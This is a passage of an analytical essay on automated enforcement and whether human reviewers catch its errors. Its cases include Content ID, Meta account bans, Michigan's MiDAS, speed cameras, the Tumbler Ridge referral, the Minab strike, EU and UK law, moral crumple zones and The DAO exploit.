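But the same figures would appear if Content ID were much less accurate. If 5% of the claims, or 110 million, were wrong and only 7% of the affected uploaders objected, there would also be 7.7 million wins. As with the Dutch figures for traffic-fine appeals, the dispute rate doesn't show whether few claims are wrong or few people object to the wrong ones.

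Uploaders have several reasons not to complain. Many earn so little from a video that a dispute isn't worth the effort, and some worry that losing a dispute could lead to a penalty against their channel. EFF argues that users lack the time and money to lobby YouTube for improvements, and that they can't leave in protest because no other platform is comparable.

MiDAS shows that a system can have a low appeal rate and still make many errors. Appeals resolved 4,955 of its fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The agency later reversed roughly 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The people accused in those cases had not appealed even though they had far more at stake than a share of advertising revenue.

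An uploader's win in a YouTube copyright dispute doesn't prove that the claim was a mistake. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant, not YouTube, reviews the dispute first and that the claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. Some rights holders presumably let valid claims expire because the video earns too little to matter. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a result that takes 30 days is "in favor" of the uploader.

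A correct match can also support a wrong claim. The software can recognise ten seconds of a song, but a critic may have a legal right to use them, or the claimant may not own the song. YouTube acknowledges that Content ID could affect lawful expression unless the rights holders who use it put in a lot of work.

YouTube could find the real error rate by having copyright lawyers examine a random sample of undisputed claims. A sample of 2,000 would be enough to tell an error rate of 0.35% from one of 5%, since it would contain about 7 mistakes in the first case and 100 in the second.

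TorrentFreak's figures favour automation in one respect. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims, more than twice the rate for automated claims. The people who file them may be less careful than the software, or they may handle the more doubtful cases.

### Account bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, Facebook and Instagram users in several countries reported that Meta had disabled their accounts, often without a clear reason. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) collects the reporting. According to TechCrunch, more than 25,500 people had signed a petition about wrongful bans by early July. The Korea Herald reported that South Korea's communications regulator had asked Meta for a written explanation.

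ABC News in Australia reported on Madison Archer, a beautician who had spent nine years building up a business account on Instagram. In June 2025, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter, Meta permanently disabled the account and accused her of child sexual exploitation. Archer appealed within minutes and lost. Meta restored the account and apologised only after ABC News contacted the company.

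On September 24, 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account she had kept for 20 years, along with her Instagram accounts, according to The Canadian Press. CBC News reported that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed would let her speak to a person, but she got another chatbot. Meta hasn't said publicly which rule she broke. Ault suspects a hacker was involved, since her account's records listed unusual login attempts shortly before the ban.

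These reports don't establish whether a person looked at the case before the ban. Archer thought that nobody could have, because a person would have seen that the video was innocent. But someone may have looked for a few seconds and agreed with the software.

Meta has admitted making many mistakes. In June 2025 it blamed a "technical error" for wrongly penalising some Facebook groups, though it didn't acknowledge a similar fault behind the wider bans. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten content removals in December 2024 may have been mistaken. By May, Meta reported it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by about half. More recently, it has said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter.

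Those figures can describe the same performance, though they sound very different. Suppose people publish a billion posts and Meta removes 5 million of them, 750,000 by mistake. The mistakes are 15% of removals but only 0.075% of all posts. Someone whose post was removed needs the first figure to judge how likely it is that Meta was wrong, but Meta now publishes the second.

A software bug can also cause errors across many cases at once, while a human moderator's mistakes affect only the cases they review. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

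### What missed violations cost

A monitor that flagged nobody would never accuse an innocent person, but it would miss every real offender, and those misses have victims too. If a platform misses an account that someone uses to exploit children, it may expose more children to abuse, which is why Meta may disable such an account after a single violation. An immediate hold can make sense in these cases even if the monitor's precision is low. But low precision also means that most of the people held are innocent, like Archer, and are under suspicion of a terrible crime. A platform that holds accounts immediately should therefore also have someone who can watch the video review each case quickly.

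Michigan's agency later had the opposite problem from the one MiDAS caused. During the Covid-19 pandemic it made at least $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments, according to Bridge Michigan, and the state probably won't recover most of it. Some improper payments go to honest people after an agency wrongly tells them they qualify, so this figure isn't a measure of fraud. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits nationwide, or 11% to 15% of the total.

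The case for automatic checks is much stronger at that level. If 11% of claims were fraudulent, and a monitor caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, about 92% of the claims it flagged would be fraudulent. (The share of money lost to fraud isn't the same as the share of claims, but it suggests how common fraud had become.) An agency could reasonably let software hold new claims during a wave of organised fraud and end the automatic holds once the wave had passed.

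Leaving everything to staff can also hurt honest people. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that Michigan's agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 cases were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had paid nothing on nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims were presumably fake, but an honest person in that queue went without money because nobody had reached the file. A false positive that nobody reviewed would have had much the same effect.

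Whether human staff could handle the workload depends on the system. At half an hour each, 2.1 million investigations would take about 580 years of full-time work, which fewer than 200 investigators could finish in three years. That would be expensive but possible, and the cost would be small next to billions of dollars in losses. For Content ID, spending one minute on each of 2.2 billion claims would occupy more than 20,000 people for a year, and most claims would need longer. YouTube could afford to review just the disputed claims instead. At ten minutes each, 12 million disputes would occupy about 1,100 people for a year.

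### Speed cameras and road deaths

Speed cameras are the best-supported case of automated detection reducing harm at a tolerable error rate. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies and found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44% near the cameras. *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (Tang, 2017) found that deaths within 500 metres of British cameras fell by 58% to 68%.

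The size of the effect is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best. Officials also tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places would have had fewer the next year even without a camera. Tang found signs that drivers sped up again more than 1.5 kilometres from a camera, which would cancel part of the benefit. Still, nearly all the studies in the 2010 review found an improvement.

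The cost of mistakes is low by comparison. Dutch appeals overturn about 2% of traffic fines. If 2% of New York City's 4.9 million camera notices were wrong, 98,000 notices would each bill someone up to $50 they didn't owe, for a total of up to $4.9 million. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they assess safety projects, so the cameras would need to prevent only one death every two or three years to outweigh the wrongful fines, even without refunds. The true error rate could be several times higher, and contesting a notice takes time, but neither would change the result much if the cameras save a few lives a year.

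This depends on the penalty being small. If each wrong notice cost the driver $5,000, as a wrongly stopped benefit might, the 98,000 mistakes would do $490 million of harm, and the cameras would have to prevent almost 40 deaths a year to make up for it. It also helps that New York has a technician inspect the images before anyone gets a bill. The fall in deaths is strong evidence for letting machines detect speeding, but it doesn't show that the city could do without the technician.

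## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, and what the law asks of them

Prior review is worth its delay only if the reviewers correct mistakes. Suppose the platform whose monitor flagged 9,990 innocent accounts now has a person look at every finding before a ban. About 100 innocent people lose their accounts if the reviewer upholds 1% of the mistaken findings, and about 5,000 do if the reviewer upholds half. The platform can truthfully say in either case that a person approved every ban.

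The monitor also flagged 990 real violators. If each reviewer recognises and bans 980 of them, 91% of the careful reviewer's bans are right, which is as good as a second automatic test would do. The careless reviewer also bans 4,995 innocent people, so only 16% of that reviewer's bans are right.

Each correction also takes more review time as the monitor improves. At three minutes a case, reviewing the 10,980 flagged accounts takes 549 hours, and even the careless reviewer corrects a mistake about every seven minutes. A better monitor might flag the same 990 violators but only 100 innocent people. Review then takes about 55 hours, and the careless reviewer corrects 50 mistakes, roughly one every 65 minutes. That reviewer also finds that the machine is right in about ten cases out of eleven, which makes it tempting to stop checking for mistakes.

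### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer usually assume the reviewer will be careful. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found little support for that assumption in the research. The article predates ChatGPT, and much of its evidence concerns software that predicts outcomes such as whether a defendant will be arrested again.

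Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents, which take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Green objects that an agency can get round such a rule by having someone sign whatever the machine produces.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Green objects that people use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often did the opposite and overrode recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found that they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.
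- Seven demand "meaningful" involvement, which usually means a reviewer who can overrule the machine, understands it and weighs the other evidence. In experiments, though, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but didn't eliminate it.

Green thinks reviewers miss mistakes partly because of the task they are given. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which can be harder than making predictions on their own.

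The *Loomis* case shows a related contradiction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may inform a sentence but not decide it, then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, since it can improve sentences only by influencing some of them.

Green's second objection is that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose the system were more responsible than the detective, and that a rule requiring human review helped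 them avoid blame.

This objection would hold even if reviewers were fairly good. A perfect reviewer could have prevented the arrest, but the city would still have been running a system whose matches were nearly all false. Michigan's unemployment agency likewise had to reverse many of the fraud findings its own staff had worked on.

Green would replace this reliance on reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to write a report explaining why the decision suits an algorithm and showing that the algorithm is accurate and fair. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to test whether they could do the job, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already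 has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council agrees. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. When the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, Green would have people decide without it.

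Testing before adoption could have helped in most of the Michigan and Australian cases. But it can't help the owner of a dismantled moped, whose problem nobody foresaw. Public approval also protects some people better than others. A city council may listen much more carefully to residents who dislike cameras on their street than to people it suspects of benefit fraud.

### Newer experiments on deference

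Some of the most worrying figures come from an earlier radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested rating, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the advice was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

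If the platform's reviewers did as badly as the radiologists, they would uphold between 5,400 and 8,000 of the 9,990 wrongful findings. The comparison is rough because radiologists rating a mammogram have more than two choices, so they can be wrong without agreeing with the AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less deference. The experiment compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, who all received advice from an AI decision-support system that was sometimes wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. In enforcement, a reviewer who rejected correct advice would let violators go.

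The experiment didn't test whether people miss a problem when the system gives no warning. If reviewers see only flagged cases, review before enforcement leaves every false negative in place.

The difference between the radiologists and the cadets suggests that people do not defer to machines at one general rate, and other research has begun to show what their deference depends on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, and people who liked AI corrected fewer mistakes.

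The reviewer's own stake in the work seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, answer questions that didn't affect them, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. When studies did find bias among experts doing realistic work, the evidence was much weaker.

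That weakens Green's claim that people in general can't oversee algorithms. But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and they still deferred heavily, so hiring qualified staff isn't enough. Experience with a good system may also make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI they know to be right most of the time, and concludes that it is hard to give them useful help.

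If a company uses a second AI instead of a human reviewer, that AI may repeat the first model's mistake by deferring to a source that seems authoritative. *Source-Dependent Deference*, a small pilot study, gave medical imaging agents false findings, and their willingness to change their answer depended on who had supposedly supplied the finding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether language models that look for security flaws in code have a similar weakness and trust a scanning tool's assurances too much.

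### When review works

Review works better when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easy, although they can increase it when they don't. If a monitor reports that a claimant earned $900 in March and attaches the payslip, an official can check the finding in a minute. If it reports only a risk score of 83, the official has to investigate the whole claim or trust the number. Dutch officials faced the same choice during the childcare benefits scandal, because nobody told them why the model had picked an application.

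Another method is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then does all the work of deciding, so the machine saves no time. An agency could reserve this method for the most serious cases, or use it on a random sample to find out how often reviewers change their minds when the machine disagrees.

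Overruling the machine should also be no harder than agreeing with it. Green mentions agencies that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, and suggests researchers test this practice. The experiment with 2,784 people gives some reason to expect it to backfire, because a tired official can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the machine. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that incentive.

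Reviewers also need information that the machine didn't use. In one of the few successes Green cites, staff using a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They were screening calls about possible neglect or abuse, so they could presumably compare the algorithm's score with what the caller had said.

An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing findings it knows to be wrong into their queue. If it plants 200 and the reviewers uphold 60, they are upholding 30% of wrongful findings. At that rate, about 3,000 of the platform's 9,990 innocent users would still lose their accounts. The planted cases have to resemble the monitor's real mistakes, and the organisation must remove them before anyone acts on them.

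The override rate is a poor substitute for this test. Some European guidance doesn't count a person who almost never disagrees with the machine as a reviewer. But if 99% of a monitor's findings are right, a perfect reviewer would overturn only 1%, and one who overturned 10% would be clearing mostly actual violators.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Employees reviewed the account, and the company banned it but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed her mother and half-brother, then five students and a staff member at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

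OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about how the company reached its decision. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required before contacting police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it.

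In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints that go further. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, had taken part in the decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns played any role.

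If OpenAI's explanation is right, the reviewers applied too high a threshold, and software with the same threshold would presumably have made the same decision, only faster. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing, and that it would refer the same account to the police today. If the complaints are right, the reviewers recognised the danger but someone with other priorities overruled them, so an automatic referral would have helped and better reviewers wouldn't have.

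Automatic referral would also have drawbacks. If a company's software flagged 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations and five of the users were planning an attack, sending every case to the police would put 9,995 other people under suspicion, many of them novelists, worried teenagers or people in distress. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm representing the plaintiffs, notes that OpenAI gave a similar reason for restraint, saying that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. With so few planned attacks among the flagged cases, it seems right to have people choose which ones to refer, but only if they are free to refer them.

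Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The plaintiffs argue that, because of this history, officers might have recognised the danger given a referral. The ban achieved little, because the attacker opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

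Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. Companies would then no longer set the threshold themselves, but someone would still have to judge whether a conversation met it.

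### Maven and the strike on Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence to help the US military choose targets. It can rank them and suggest which unit and weapon to use. It doesn't enforce rules or fire anything, and Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers supposedly review every target before a strike. Maven is therefore an extreme test of whether a person can check a machine's recommendations as fast as it makes them.

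With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though officers could have had longer to review each target because many people worked at once and planners had selected some targets years earlier. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former American official, called the time for review "exceedingly small" and said that mistakes would follow.

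On the first day, a strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab killed 156 people according to O'Connor, 157 according to a United Nations mission and more than 170 according to Klare. Most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by late November, so the cause remains in dispute.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who say the site was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades. The school stood on a former military compound. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information that a school was there. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

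Another account gives Maven a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the military's internal review. They said military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended it as a target, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Retired general David Petraeus, giving his own assessment, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

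Both accounts could be true. If the records were wrong, Maven and its reviewers would have made the same mistake because they relied on the same information. More time helps only if reviewers use it to check other sources, so an officer with a whole afternoon and the same file might still have approved the strike.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Some targeting experts think software could help by checking each target against public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. This would use automation to stop a strike instead of speeding it up, and a false alarm would usually cause only a delay.

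A slower military might have hit the school anyway. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. But if people and software err at the same rate, a system that lets the military strike ten times as many targets will produce ten times as many mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

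### Europe's rule against fully automated decisions

Few laws ask how many mistakes a reviewer catches. They are more concerned with whether a person takes part, and at what stage.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. By default, a human must therefore review such a decision before it takes effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention after the decision, give their side and contest it. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them.

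The article doesn't distinguish a hold from a sanction, so an automatic account freeze could fall under it if the effects were serious enough. But the article protects people, so a monitor that only blocks an AI agent's command will usually fall outside it.

The European Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score, and the agency declined to reveal how it had weighed the information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, a company could avoid the rule by having its employees follow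 scores produced by another firm's software.

A company that sells fraud scores to banks could be in the same position. If the banks nearly always freeze an account when its score is high, putting a bank employee at the end of the process may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

Courts in Amsterdam have disagreed about how much human involvement is enough. Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, and it said that a specialist team had examined the software's findings and made the decisions. In 2021 the district court accepted this and found that the decisions weren't solely automated. The court of appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber hadn't shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic, and that Uber hadn't explained the team's qualifications or talked with the drivers about the accusations. Under the appeal ruling,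 unless an exception applies, Article 22 requires human review before the decision, and the company must be able to show that the review was real.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. More cases would then be reviewed after the decision rather than before it. The proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act.

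### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers AI systems that the EU considers high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it.

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to review each case, either before or after the decision. Supervision by a person who can step in, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "on the loop", could satisfy the article if it is effective.

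Systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits are an exception. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Such a waiver could remove the second check in a case like the Detroit arrest.

Article 14 also names automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness is a weak remedy if Green is right that training and instructions to check the machine don't eliminate the bias.

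These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

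### Platforms, Britain and California

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, as long as they tell users about it. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide those complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. This human review comes after the platform has acted, and small companies are generally exempt from providing it.

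The rule would have mattered to Madison Archer and Jasmine Ault, whose appeals to Meta failed, if they had lived in the EU. But it still allows very cursory review. "Supervision" might mean that an employee reads each complaint, or that one employee oversees software that sorts thousands of complaints and personally examines only a few.

Britain kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the new provisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions by machine as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. By default, human review now comes after the decision rather than before it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

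The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This addresses the crudest rubber-stamping Green described, but it doesn't settle whether a reviewer who has two minutes and nearly always agrees is meaningfully involved.

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to review its output before it acted, along with other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The reviewer would then have had something to compare with the machine's finding, similar to the condition that helped in Allegheny County. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice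 requirements would cover even harmless tools.

| Rule | Review it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prior review by default, later review under the contract and consent exceptions | In force |
| *SCHUFA* judgment | The same, including for scores on which others rely heavily | Decided in 2023 |
| Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber | The same, and prior review must be more than symbolic | Decided in 2023 |
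| AI Act, Article 14 | Neither for most systems, prior review for remote biometric identification | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Later review of complaints | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Later review, with stricter limits for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
| California SB 7 | Prior review before discipline or dismissal | Vetoed in 2025 |

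None of these rules limits the share of wrongful findings that reviewers may uphold, so a platform could comply with all of them even if its qualified, well-trained staff approved half of the monitor's mistakes. Regulators could ask for the results of a test that plants known mistakes among the cases staff review, which would show whether staff correct the monitor or simply approve its findings.

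## Who answers for a system that enforces its own rules, and who can stop it

Testing reviewers can show how many of the machine's mistakes they miss, but not who should answer for those mistakes. If nobody reviewed a case, there may be no obvious person to hold responsible.

Suppose a city's software wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit, and the tenant loses the flat. The councillors who wrote the rule never meant it to cover such a case. The programmer followed the specification. The vendor says the city chose the threshold for stopping payments, and the benefits office says it relied on the vendor's software. All of this can be true, because each party's choices contributed to the loss, though nobody decided to stop this tenant's payments.

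The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996, as Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Nissenbaum listed three other obstacles to holding anyone accountable for software: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies own programs without accepting liability for them.

Courts don't always accept these excuses. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2024 American ruling against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The ruling let a claim proceed that Workday had acted as the employer's agent. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over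 several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

The Air Canada customer knew which company to sue, but the tenant would first have to find out who chose the threshold. The tenant might then learn, as Michigan's claimants did, that the law was too unclear to hold the officials in charge liable.

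### When the nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her glancing down just before the crash. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its software was driving, and that braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver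 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

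News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. The rules for certifying autopilots encouraged this. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

In both cases the operator made a serious mistake, but Elish objects that the search for causes tended to stop there. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so her argument is about who takes the blame when it fails.

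The operator doesn't always get the blame when an automated system causes harm. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known.

A benefits official who must approve 200 fraud findings a day is in a position much like the safety driver's. The official has little time and little information, but signs every decision. If the agency no longer requires the official's approval, it could instead blame an on-call engineer who had 30 seconds to cancel the software's action.

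### The DAO

In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", tested what happens when nobody is in charge of a system. The fund ran on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together). A program on that ledger held the fund's money, and investors voted on how to spend it. Ethereum's promoters had promised applications that "run exactly as programmed", with no fraud, censorship or outside interference.

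In May 2016, Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, and two colleagues publicly called for a moratorium on the fund, which had nearly $200 million at risk. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that the warning was so urgent that they published it before finishing it. Three weeks later, on June 17, someone began draining the fund.

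An investor who wanted to leave had to "split" some money off into a new fund, called a child DAO. In simplified form, the program did this in three steps:

1. It looked up the investor's balance.
2. It moved that amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, to the child DAO, and ran some code that the investor had supplied.
3. It set the investor's balance to zero.

The attacker's code triggered another split during step 2. The program hadn't yet reached step 3, so it still had the old balance on record and paid again. An attacker with a balance of 100 ether who repeated this 20 times would get 2,000 ether. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, described the flaw the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016).

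The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $60 million. That was 5% of all ether in existence, and another 10% was still at risk. Fortune (2016) quoted a letter, supposedly from the attacker, whose writer said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code and thanked The DAO for the reward.

The letter's argument had some merit under the coded rules. Investors thought they had agreed that each person could withdraw only their own share, but nobody had correctly written that limit into the program. The DAO therefore enforced its rules as coded, even though almost nobody had meant to adopt them.

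No manager could freeze the fund, and nobody could edit the program. But a waiting period also applied to the child DAO, so the attacker couldn't spend the ether yet. On June 28, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog Sirer contributed to, reported that the attacker would have to wait at least another 17 days. The delay gave people time to try three responses.

The first was to copy the attack. On June 21, a group of volunteers began using the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach, and the program allowed this just as it had allowed the theft. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* puts the amount at about 8.1 million ether.

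Ethereum's developers then planned a "soft fork", a change that would make miners, whose computers added transactions to the ledger, reject any that moved the stolen ether. Two days before it was due to start, Sirer and two students found a flaw. Ethereum normally charges users for computing time, but Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the soft fork would let people run programs without paying, so an attacker could clog the network. The developers abandoned the plan.

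On July 20 they released a "hard fork", a new version of Ethereum that moved the ether to an account where investors could reclaim it. The Ethereum Foundation (2016), which supported Ethereum's development, had let an online poll decide whether its software would adopt the fork by default. Votes counted in proportion to the ether each voter held, and 85% were in favour, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*.

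Some people rejected the new version and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed. Fortune (2016) reported in September that the thief still controlled about 5% of that network's currency, worth about $7 million.

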